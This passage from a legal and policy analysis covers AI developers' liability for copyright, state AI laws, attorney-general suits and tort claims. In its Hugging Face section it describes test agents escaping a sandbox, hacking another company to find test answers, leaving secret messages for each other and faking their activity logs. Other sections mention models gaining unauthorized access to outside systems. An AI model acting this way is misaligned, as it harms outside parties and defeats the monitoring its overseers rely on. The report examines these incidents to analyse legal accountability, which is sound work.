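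Chhabria's ruling gives developers limited comfort. He described a theory of "market dilution", in which a model trained on books floods the market with competing text, reducing human authors' sales. Meta won partly because the plaintiffs had no evidence of this. Later plaintiffs know they need such evidence, and the amount of AI-written text on sale has presumably grown since.

The first appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. Ross Intelligence had built a legal search tool to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. It trained the tool on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law written by editors. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that on September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit held that 2,243 of these headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's copying was not fair use. Ross had already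 shut down in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit.

It is unclear how much the ruling hurts frontier developers. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case, but that copyright lawyers expect plaintiffs to use its reasoning almost immediately. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, while the main suits against OpenAI and Anthropic are in New York and California. Its reasoning seems most dangerous to developers when a chatbot competes directly with the material it learned from. A novelist would struggle to show that readers ask Claude for a story instead of buying her book. A newspaper whose readers ask ChatGPT for the day's news has a better argument, as does a publisher that sells licenses to lyrics websites.

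The Justice Department sided with developers on September 1, 2026, when it filed a statement in the New York litigation against OpenAI urging the court to reject broad theories of liability for using copyrighted works (*Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security*, 2026). The judge doesn't have to follow the statement. As of November 5, US courts had not settled whether developers may train on copyrighted work (Williams, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026).

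### Sums demanded and sums paid

*Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026), from the law blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, put the number of suits at 113 in May. The suits name most of the large developers, and some name companies that are not frontier developers, such as Adobe and Roblox. A few of the suits account for most of the money.

The music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in October 2023 over 499 songs. After the Bartz case revealed the pirate downloads, the publishers tried to add a piracy claim. Anthropic successfully opposed this, according to PPC Land's *Music publishers sue Anthropic for $3 billion over pirated songs*. The publishers responded in January 2026 with a second suit over more than 20,000 songs. Their *Complaint* (2026) accuses Anthropic of uploading as well as downloading, because BitTorrent, the file-sharing system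 it allegedly used, sends pieces of a file to other users while fetching the rest. The uploading claim is harder to defend as fair use, because sending copies to other users does not help train a model.

Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sued Anthropic in August 2026, seeking up to $150,000 per song and up to $25,000 for each removal of copyright information (Hong, 2026, *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft*). BMG and Round Hill Music have sued too, which makes five music suits. Because each publisher owns thousands of songs, none of them needs class certification, so Anthropic can't defeat these cases by opposing it. Sony Music Publishing's *Complaint* (2026) also names two of the company's founders, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann, as defendants, as does the January suit.

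Anthropic relies on Alsup's ruling that training is fair use and told Fortune that the August suit recycles old allegations. In September it asked the court to reject the original publishers' claims, arguing that they had no example of Claude producing infringing lyrics and that any one piece of training data has only a marginal effect on a model (MLex's *Anthropic files reply for judgment against music publishers' US copyright claims* (2026)). These are decent arguments about training, but they help Anthropic less against the piracy claims, since Alsup has already ruled against it once on piracy.

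OpenAI has no favorable ruling on training. Judge Sidney Stein in New York oversees the combined suits by The New York Times, other publishers and groups of authors. City AM's *OpenAI could face more hurdles for IPO than Anthropic* reported that written arguments on whether he could decide the main issues without a trial would run until October 2026, and that any trials might take place in 2027. The Times has spoken of billions of dollars in damages, but nobody has established how many works are at stake.

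The number of works could vary enormously depending on what counts as one. For statutory damages, copyright law treats all parts of a compilation as one work. If each day's newspaper were one work, ten years of the Times would be about 3,650 works, worth at most $548 million. If each article were a separate work, the maximum would be many times higher. The Times can argue for counting articles separately because it also publishes them individually online. The authors have a simpler case because a novel is plainly one work. They also accuse OpenAI of taking books from pirate libraries. If they proved this for as many books as were on the Bartz list and settled at the same rate, OpenAI would owe another $1.5 billion.

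| Case | Works | Maximum or sum demanded | At $3,000 per work | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | 482,460 | $72.4 billion | $1.5 billion (agreed) | about $1.05 billion |
| Music publishers v. Anthropic, 2023 | 499 | $75 million | $1.5 million | none known |
| Music publishers v. Anthropic, January 2026 | over 20,000 | over $3 billion | $60 million | none known |
| Sony and Warner Chappell v. Anthropic, August 2026 | thousands, perhaps tens of thousands | possibly billions | $30 million if 10,000 songs | none known |
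| Authors who left the Bartz settlement | nearly 500 | $75 million | $1.5 million | none known |
| The New York Times and others v. OpenAI | disputed | billions | unclear | none known |

The $150,000 per work that plaintiffs demand is 50 times the Bartz rate of $3,000. The cost of the music suits is probably somewhere in between. A popular song earns licensing fees every year, and large publishers can afford to hold out for more than a class of authors could. Sony and Warner argue in their complaint that Anthropic treated the $1.5 billion as a cost of doing business, so they evidently don't regard $3,000 per work as a fair price. At $30,000 a song, ten times the Bartz rate, the January suit would cost about $600 million.

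Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, ahead of its stock offering. In an excerpt quoted in ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld's *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (2026), the company warns that the application of some copyright doctrines to model training "has not been authoritatively resolved" by courts in the US or elsewhere. It also defends its practices as a good-faith reading of fair use. The warning is weak evidence of how worried the company is. Investors can sue over a risk that a prospectus leaves out, so lawyers include every one they can think of. Anthropic's risk section runs to nearly 100 pages.

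Uncertainty about the size of the claims may itself harm developers. Tamlin Bason, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told City AM that copyright is a central risk for AI companies going public because the potential liability is "so hard to quantify". Executives who agree would value a fixed limit on copyright damages, even a fairly high one.

### Would a safe harbor cover any of this?

None of the main safe harbor bills seems to offer that limit. The RISE Act, a federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, concerns errors that AI products make when professionals such as doctors use them, not the downloading of pirated novels. California's SB 813 and Illinois's SB 3444 are state bills, so they couldn't block federal copyright claims. Preempting state AI rules wouldn't affect those claims either.

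This weakens the offer more for some developers than for others. OpenAI faces about 70 injury suits as well as its copyright cases, so a safe harbor for injuries would remove a cost it already bears. Anthropic faces billions of dollars in copyright demands but none of the chatbot injury suits described earlier, so the same safe harbor would protect it mainly from claims that nobody has brought. In 2025, Anthropic told two courts that a copyright case might destroy it, and immunity from injury suits would not have reduced that risk.

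Congress could fix this, because it writes copyright law and can change the remedies. It could declare training lawful, or set a fee that developers must pay for each work. It could also abolish statutory damages for developers that accept oversight, so that owners could recover only their actual losses. If those losses were $20 a book, that would have cut Anthropic's bill in Bartz from $1.5 billion to about $10 million. Developers would find relief on that scale attractive, and advocates of trading relief for oversight might well ask why nobody has offered it.

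Congress has granted conditional copyright relief before. Since 1998, websites have been able to avoid damages over material their users upload if they remove it when the owner complains. In 2018 Congress stopped songwriters from claiming statutory damages from streaming services that had tried in good faith to find and pay them. In return, copyright owners got a quick way to have pirated copies removed under the 1998 law and a better system for collecting royalties under the 2018 law. If developers got copyright relief in exchange for safety inspections, officials would get access, but authors would lose legal claims and get nothing in return.

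Authors and publishers would fight a safe harbor that covered copyright claims, and they are well organized. After the Ross ruling, the Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for copyright owners, published *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). Record companies, film studios and newspapers would presumably oppose the safe harbor too. Copyright owners have allies in both parties. Music Business Worldwide reported on a Republican-led congressional hearing that included an accusation of the "largest domestic piracy of IP in our nation's history". Owners who have already sued could argue that canceling their claims would take their property without compensation, which the Constitution forbids. Congress might avoid that fight by limiting the safe harbor to future copying, but developers would then still owe whatever they owe for the pirated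 libraries.

A bill covering both subjects would also be harder to pass than a narrower one. A senator who favors safety testing may oppose shielding AI companies from copyright claims because thousands of songwriters live in her state, and one who wants to protect AI companies may dislike the inspections.

Developers may not need to give up anything for this relief. They have already won two training rulings in California, and the Justice Department is supporting them in New York with a brief that can't require OpenAI to open its records in return. They can also reduce future claims on their own by buying books and licensing news. They would want a deal much more if an appeals court held that training a chatbot is not fair use, since every registered work in the training data could then carry at least $750 in damages. But copyright owners would then have much more to lose from a deal and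 would oppose it even harder.

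## How much do state AI laws and attorneys general add?

The penalties in the new state AI laws are too small to matter much to a frontier developer. The main law, California's SB 53, allows at most $1 million per violation, and no developer is known to have paid that much. State attorneys general can demand far more under older consumer protection laws, because a court may count a separate violation for every person a company misled. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT when California sued it in November 2026 over a cyberattack by its AI agents. A safe harbor that blocked only private lawsuits would not stop any of these state lawsuits.

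### What the AI statutes can cost

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, shows that the law covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any critical safety incident within 15 days. They also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

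A large developer that breaks one of these rules owes a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on the severity of the violation. Legislators had considered a maximum of $10 million before lowering it, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, although employees can sue a developer that punishes them for reporting a danger. The penalty section doesn't mention smaller developers, so one that failed to report an incident would owe nothing under it.

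New York's RAISE Act was tougher when the legislature passed it, with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. While the bill awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, MultiState (2025) suggested that she might request amendments to bring it closer to SB 53, and she did. The amended act lowers the maximums to $1 million and $3 million, and only the state can sue. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026).

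California's SB 243 lets private individuals sue operators of companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind her at least every three hours that she is talking to a machine and should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of her actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus lawyers' fees. Character.AI clearly falls under this law. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is a general assistant, though many of the families suing OpenAI describe the kind of relationship the law covers.

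Suppose a developer publishes one model report late, makes two misleading statements about its testing, fails to report one incident and breaks its own framework three times. Those seven violations would cost at most $7 million under SB 53, which is 1.4% of a year's revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large and a much smaller share for OpenAI. They would cost up to $19 million under the RAISE Act. If a chatbot company never programmed the three-hour reminder, and 200,000 Californian teenagers could each show one violation and some resulting injury, it would owe them $200 million under SB 243.

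| Law | Who can sue for these sums | Maximum | Seven violations | One violation for each of 200,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California attorney general | $1 million per violation | $7 million | Penalty doesn't depend on users |
| RAISE Act | New York attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | $19 million | Penalty doesn't depend on users |
| SB 243 | Injured users | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if greater | $7,000 | $200 million |
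| California's Unfair Competition Law | Attorney general and some local prosecutors | $2,500 per violation | $17,500 | $500 million |
| Florida's consumer protection law | Florida officials | $10,000 per violation | $70,000 | $2 billion |

A thousand users with $1,000 claims cost a company as much as one SB 53 violation at the maximum. For a company with hundreds of millions of users, a small sum owed to each user is therefore much more dangerous than a large penalty that doesn't grow with the number of users. The $200 million figure is probably too high for SB 243, because most teenagers who didn't get a reminder would struggle to show any injury, and a court would have to certify a class before their claims were worth enough for a lawyer to pursue. But the total could be several times higher if each missed reminder counts separately.

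California has announced no penalties under SB 53. At an August 2026 hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody can owe anything under the RAISE Act yet, and no award under SB 243 is publicly known.

OpenAI doesn't seem to fear SB 53. In August 2026 it asked California to amend the law to expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had good reason to look responsible that month, so the request may be weak evidence of its preferences. Still, a company that saw the law as a serious financial threat would be unlikely to ask the state to expand it.

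### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, so that it could measure their ability accurately. The models ran as agents, which take many steps on a computer without a person directing each one, inside a closed test environment called a sandbox. The sandbox's only link to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service, then moved from machine to machine in OpenAI's network until they reached one with internet access.

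From there they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. They got in with stolen credentials and another unknown flaw. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI let in to investigate, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The attack involved more than 17,000 separate actions, according to the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), and lasted about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents opened five customer datasets.

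Hugging Face detected the intruders, shut them out and announced the breach on July 16 without knowing whose they were. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI made its own announcement on July 21.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on August 10 that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law requires developers to report most incidents only if they cause serious harm. A developer must report a loss of control, or a theft of its model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), only if someone is hurt. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The hack hurt nobody and caused far less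 than $1 billion in damage.

Deception is the only ground for a report that doesn't require harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deception. The law excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking rather than deception of its own staff. KQED overstated the exclusion when it wrote that it covers the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

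Snow's answer is therefore debatable, and he gave it before METR published its findings in late August. Even if a court disagreed with him, OpenAI would owe at most $1 million for one unreported incident.

While revising the bill in 2025, legislators limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that states extend the reporting duty to near misses and to incidents during testing. It also recommends pilot safe harbors for developers that report early and candidly. A developer that doesn't report an incident avoids bad publicity and perhaps a subpoena, and the penalty if anyone finds out is low, at most $1 million.

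### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the break-in and then served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September. On November 16 he sued the company and the nonprofit foundation that controls it. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two laws on its first page, both much older than SB 53.

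The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while removing their safeguards during testing and ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. This part of the case looks fairly strong, because the state can compare what OpenAI promised with what it knew. OpenAI can reply that general assurances about safety are too vague to mislead anyone.

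Bonta also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, which in California means interference with rights that a community or a considerable number of people share. Officials traditionally used this law against polluted rivers and blocked roads. Such interference is hard to show here because the agents broke into a few organizations' computers and most Californians noticed nothing. Bonta responds that the next escape could threaten anything that relies on a computer or an internet connection.

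Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. California judges accepted a nuisance claim against companies that had promoted lead paint. A trial court ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion to remove the paint, and they settled for $305 million in 2019 after an appeals court narrowed the order. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment over opioids.

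Bonta wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the practices and remove the danger. He also wants restitution, any profits OpenAI made from the practices, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The profits may be small, since OpenAI ran these tests internally and did not sell the results.

The penalties could be small or very large, depending on what the judge counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counts once, the two defendants would owe at most $400,000 between them. If the judge instead counts one violation for each of a million Californians who read a misleading statement, the maximum is $5 billion. California's supreme court allowed prosecutors to count one violation per victim in People v. Jayhill (1973), a case about encyclopedia salesmen. In 2022, a state appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing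 of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted the company's marketing communications and charged $1,250 for each. Even if OpenAI loses, its penalty will probably be far below $5 billion, because judges must weigh how serious the conduct was and can choose any sum below the maximum.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic has reported that Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during tests, which supports his point about other labs. That doesn't help OpenAI much if the state can prove that OpenAI misled people, but it suggests Anthropic might face a similar suit.

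California's lawsuit against OpenAI has barely started, and no ruling is publicly known. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reports that Bonta used his November 22 newsletter to repeat his claim that OpenAI had put growth and speed ahead of safety.

### State suits over chatbots and children

Kentucky's January 2026 suit against Character.AI was the first by a state against a chatbot company over harm to children. Florida filed the first state-led suit against OpenAI on June 1, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Attorney General James Uthmeier alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings.

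Florida is suing OpenAI on a broad set of claims: four of deceptive or unfair practices, two of negligence, two of product liability, one of fraud and one of public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The state wants up to $10,000 per violation, damages and surrender of profits, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). It also wants a court order to stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

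The Florida Attorney General is also asking the court to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. If courts allow that, executives deciding whether to accept a safe harbor will want to know whether it protects them as well as the company.

By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. Boone reports that they accuse it of hurting children, giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

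None of the eight suits is known to have ended, so their cost has to be estimated from other industries. In 2022 the e-cigarette company Juul agreed to pay $438.5 million to 33 states and Puerto Rico over marketing to teenagers, an average of about $13 million each. In March 2026, according to news reports, a New Mexico jury awarded $375 million in the state's case against Meta over children's safety on its platforms. If OpenAI had to pay eight states, it would owe about $100 million at Juul's average and $3 billion at the amount awarded in New Mexico.

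The state chatbot suits seem most likely to cost developers a few hundred million dollars in total, which is about the same range as the pending private injury suits. Companies usually settle with states, and attorneys general often care more about changing a product and announcing a win than about getting the largest possible sum. But each new state that sues can seek penalties on behalf of all its residents, without needing to find a family willing to go to court.

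### Injunctions, subpoenas and paperwork

A court order that changes how a developer works could cost it more than any of these penalties. For example, a judge might make a developer rebuild its test environments before it trains anything new, delaying a model by two months. If the model would have earned $300 million a month, the developer would get $600 million of revenue later than planned, and would lose some of it for good if customers moved to a competitor meanwhile. SB 53 penalties would take 600 violations at the maximum to reach $600 million. The order might cost very little, though, if it required only what the developer had already decided to do. OpenAI had said before the suit that it was isolating its test environments further, restricting internet access and adding monitoring.

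Document demands cost less, but they come from many offices at once. A coalition of 15 states wrote to OpenAI on August 4, demanding that it preserve its records (The Next Web, *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena on August 24. Each demand requires lawyers to search internal messages and test logs, and may turn up something that another state or a family's lawyer can use.

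OpenAI has so far given California little information. Attorney General Bonta complains that the company answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI may have calculated that fighting him would do it less harm than handing over the documents. If so, officials would have to offer quite a lot in a safe harbor to get records like these in return.

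Complying with several states' AI laws seems to be the smallest of these costs. California's reporting deadline is 15 days and New York's is 72 hours, so a developer can meet both by always reporting within 72 hours. SB 53 lets developers put the required information in the model cards they already publish. It also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own. If a developer needed 20 extra lawyers and safety staff at $500,000 each, it would pay $10 million a year. Developers may worry more about future laws than current ones, since any state could pass a much stricter rule.

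### What a shield against private suits would leave

If Congress or a state barred private injury suits against developers that accept oversight, those developers would probably escape both the families' suits and the $1,000 claims under SB 243. They would still face penalties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Attorneys general could still sue them for deceiving the public, subpoena their records and ask judges to make them change how they test models. OpenAI would remain a defendant in California and in each of the states suing it over ChatGPT.

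The shield's effect on Florida's suit could depend on its wording. The suit includes four negligence and product liability counts. A law that barred all tort claims, whoever brings them, might remove those four and possibly the nuisance count, while a law that barred only claims by private persons would remove none. The deceptive practices claims would survive either version, and they are the ones whose penalties multiply with the number of people misled.

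Preempting state AI laws wouldn't affect suits under general consumer protection law unless Congress overrode that law too, which attorneys general of both parties would surely resist. Even full compliance with SB 53 doesn't protect a developer from suits like Bonta's, because the act's duties are in addition to those under other laws.

Attorneys general can trade relief for oversight by settling, without a new statute. Bonta could drop his demand for penalties if OpenAI let an outside monitor inspect its test environments and report to his office, and a judge could make that agreement binding. The settlement would end an existing suit against OpenAI, which a shield against private claims can't do.

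## Would a developer have to pay for a disaster caused by its models?

Whether a developer would have to pay depends a good deal on who does the damage. If a developer's own agent broke into other companies' computers and wrecked them, the developer would probably have to pay for the repairs. If a criminal used its model to kill hundreds of people, the developer might owe billions of dollars or nothing at all. No US court seems to have ruled on either kind of case. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents settle who pays for the damage agents do or how careful their developers have to be.

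Two hypothetical disasters illustrate the question. In the first, a man planning to gas a railway station has been stuck on one step for months. He gets past the safeguards on a frontier developer's chatbot, which solves the step for him, and 400 people die. In the second, a developer is testing an agent inside the company when it escapes onto the internet, breaks into the computers of 300 businesses, including several large trucking firms, and overwrites their files. Repairs cost $200 million. Shops and factories whose deliveries never arrive lose another $3 billion in sales, although their computers were untouched.

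### When a criminal uses the model

The families of the dead must show that the developer owed them a duty of care. That is normally easy, but judges are sometimes reluctant to find a duty when the losses are huge. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges have limited liability they considered "enormous" or "indeterminate". In Strauss v. Belle Realty (1985), a man had fallen on a dark staircase during the 1977 blackout, which Con Edison's gross negligence had caused. New York's highest court held that the company owed him no duty, because his landlord was its customer for the lights on those stairs and a wider duty would have exposed it to claims from millions of people. A court with the same worry might hold that a developer owes no duty to strangers whom its users attack.

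The killer's own crime is probably a bigger obstacle to holding a developer liable. After the Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the company that they said had made the fertilizer in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected the suit in 1998, treating the bombers' crime as the legal cause of the deaths. Another appeals court did the same in 1999 in a suit against the makers of fertilizer used in the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. But in 2003 a federal judge in New York let victims of the September 11 attacks sue the airlines and Boeing. He reasoned that the crash of a hijacked plane was the kind of danger that passenger screening and secure cockpit doors are meant to prevent.

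A developer that runs its chatbot on its own servers looks more like the airlines. It can watch for people planning attacks and refuse to help them, while a fertilizer company doesn't know what happens to a bag after a farmer buys it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, observes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody can build a gun that works for home defense but not for murder, whereas developers are already working on safeguards against the bad uses of their models. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of its control over how the model is used, so it could cite the fertilizer cases with more confidence. The families would reply that it chose to give up that control.

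If the case reached a jury, the families would have to show that the developer was careless. Weil doubts that they could. When a driver hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether he needed such a large car. Weil expects courts likewise to ask whether the developer did the usual testing and training, not whether it should have released a model that nobody fully understands. On this view, a developer that follows standard practice is fairly safe, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

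Van der Merwe and colleagues expect more from negligence law. They think a developer could plausibly be liable under existing law if it released a model without carefully evaluating how criminals might misuse it. Their position is closer to Weil's than it looks, because the developer in their example skipped precautions, while the one in Weil's took all the standard ones. The outcome is harder to predict for a developer that tested its model, found that it could help with chemical weapons, and released it anyway with the same safeguards as everyone else. A jury might well call that careless, but Weil's argument implies that a judge may never let the jury consider the release decision.

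State safety laws could increase a developer's liability by more than their small penalties suggest. Courts often treat violating a statute as strong evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A $1 million fine under California's SB 53 would barely affect a frontier developer, but proof that it had broken its own published safety framework could help 400 families win a negligence suit.

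The families would also have to prove causation by showing that the man would have failed without this model and that a reasonable safeguard would have stopped him. On the first point, the developer will answer that he could have found the missing step in a textbook or asked a competitor's model. Chat logs would help the families a lot, but if he had run a downloaded model on his own computer, there might be no logs, and the families might never learn that he had used AI. Evidence about the developer's choices would also be hard to get. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI labs disclose so little about their testing and safety measures that liability is difficult to establish after something goes wrong.

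Negligence law covers death and injury more readily than any other kind of harm, so families who got this far would collect. At $6 million per death, the developer would owe $2.4 billion. A jury might assign part of the fault to the killer, but juries don't always blame the criminal most. In 2005 a New York jury put 68% of the fault for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing on the Port Authority, which owned the building, and 32% on the terrorists. (The state's highest court later threw out the verdict because the Port Authority is a public body.)

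### When the developer's own agent escapes

The 300 businesses have a better case than the families. The developer had to take reasonable care not to damage their property, and no third party committed a crime that led to their losses. The developer also can't rely on terms of service, because it has no contract with businesses that its agent chose on its own. By contrast, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, CrowdStrike could point to customer contracts that limited what it owed.

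The developer would also struggle to call the escape unforeseeable, because every developer now knows that agents can escape from tests. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists several real incidents from 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face. It also lists OpenAI's admission that its agents hijacked a German wiki to use as a message board and got into a nonpublic Australian government Medicare portal. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during testing, and Google has revealed that Gemini hacked three companies.

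Causation is simpler than in the gas attack. One company built the agent, ran it and kept its logs, and the businesses can demand those logs once they sue. They may need time to work out whom to sue, though, since Hugging Face at first didn't know whose agents had attacked it.

The businesses would still need to prove carelessness. They probably couldn't avoid this by suing under product liability, because the developer never sold or released the agent. Under product liability's malfunction doctrine, if a new car's steering fails on an ordinary road, the owner can ask a jury to infer a defect without identifying the faulty part. Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt a similar rule in negligence cases where a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect. Breaking into 300 companies surely qualifies.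 The businesses could then take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong.

Under California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not defend themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A developer therefore couldn't use the defense that its agent decided to break in by itself. A plaintiff still needs a claim, and the developer can still argue that it took ordinary care, that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, that its agent didn't cause the damage, or that the victims had left their own systems badly secured.

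Claims that require intent are a weak option. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. The same law also bars suits over negligently designed software. An employer has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit at work, but US law doesn't treat an AI agent as a person who can commit one. Weil has warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and that existing law might not make anyone pay for it. In the invented case, the businesses could sue for negligence if the developer was careless, but Weil's warning holds if the developer was careful and its agent escaped anyway. A Rhode Island bill described by AI Frontiers would fill part of this gap by presuming that an AI had whatever mental state a tort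 requires, unless the defendant proved otherwise.

The shops and factories would probably get nothing. US courts generally refuse to compensate people who lose money because of damage to somebody else's property. After a gas leak near Los Angeles forced thousands of residents to move out in 2015, local businesses sued the gas company for lost trade. California's supreme court rejected their claim in 2019 because they had suffered neither injury nor property damage. Under the same rule, the developer would not have to pay for $3 billion of the $3.2 billion in losses from the escaped agent. It might not have to pay for all of the remaining $200 million either, because courts disagree about whether erased data counts as damaged property.

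Ramakrishnan would let plaintiffs recover purely financial losses through negligence claims when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. This would help people whom an agent had defrauded or whose bank accounts it had emptied. It seems less likely to help the shops, which lost money indirectly because of damage to the trucking firms.

The odds in this table are invented, and they assume that the disaster has already happened.

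| Step | Gas attack | Escaped agent |
|---|---|---|
| The court finds a duty of care | 80% | 95% |
| The harm was foreseeable and no crime cuts off liability | 60% | 90% |
| The jury finds carelessness | 50% | 70% |
| The plaintiffs prove causation | 50% | 90% |
| The plaintiffs win on all four | 12% | 54% |
| Loss they can recover | $2.4 billion | $200 million |
| Expected payment | $288 million | $108 million |

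The case against the developer is far weaker for the gas attack than for the escaped agent, but the expected payment is larger. If courts also let the shops and factories recover damages, the expected payment for the escaped agent would rise to about $1.7 billion. If an appeals court held that a user's crime always cuts off the developer's liability, the developer would pay nothing for the gas attack, however careless it had been.

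### Strict liability and punitive damages

Weil wants courts to add frontier AI to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, alongside blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, because developers are building powerful systems they don't understand. He also argues that developers know more about their models than any regulator does, and will use this knowledge fully only if they must pay for harm whether or not they followed best practice.

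Under strict liability, plaintiffs wouldn't have to prove carelessness, so that row of the table would drop out. Their chance of winning would double to 24% in the gas attack and rise to 77% for the escaped agent. The families in the gas attack would still have to prove causation and show that the killer's crime doesn't relieve the developer of liability, so strict liability alone would help them less than its advocates tend to imply.

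Ramakrishnan thinks negligence is the better rule because it is flexible enough for a technology with so many uses and takes more account of the benefits to people who never pay the developer. Weil replies that if those benefits exceed the risks, developers and their customers should be willing to go on at roughly the same pace and cover the damage through higher prices. That reply works only for benefits that customers pay for, not for those that spread to everyone else, as when a model helps a scientist find a cure. But outsiders gain rather little from a company's internal test of a hacking agent, so Weil's argument is stronger for the second disaster than for the first.

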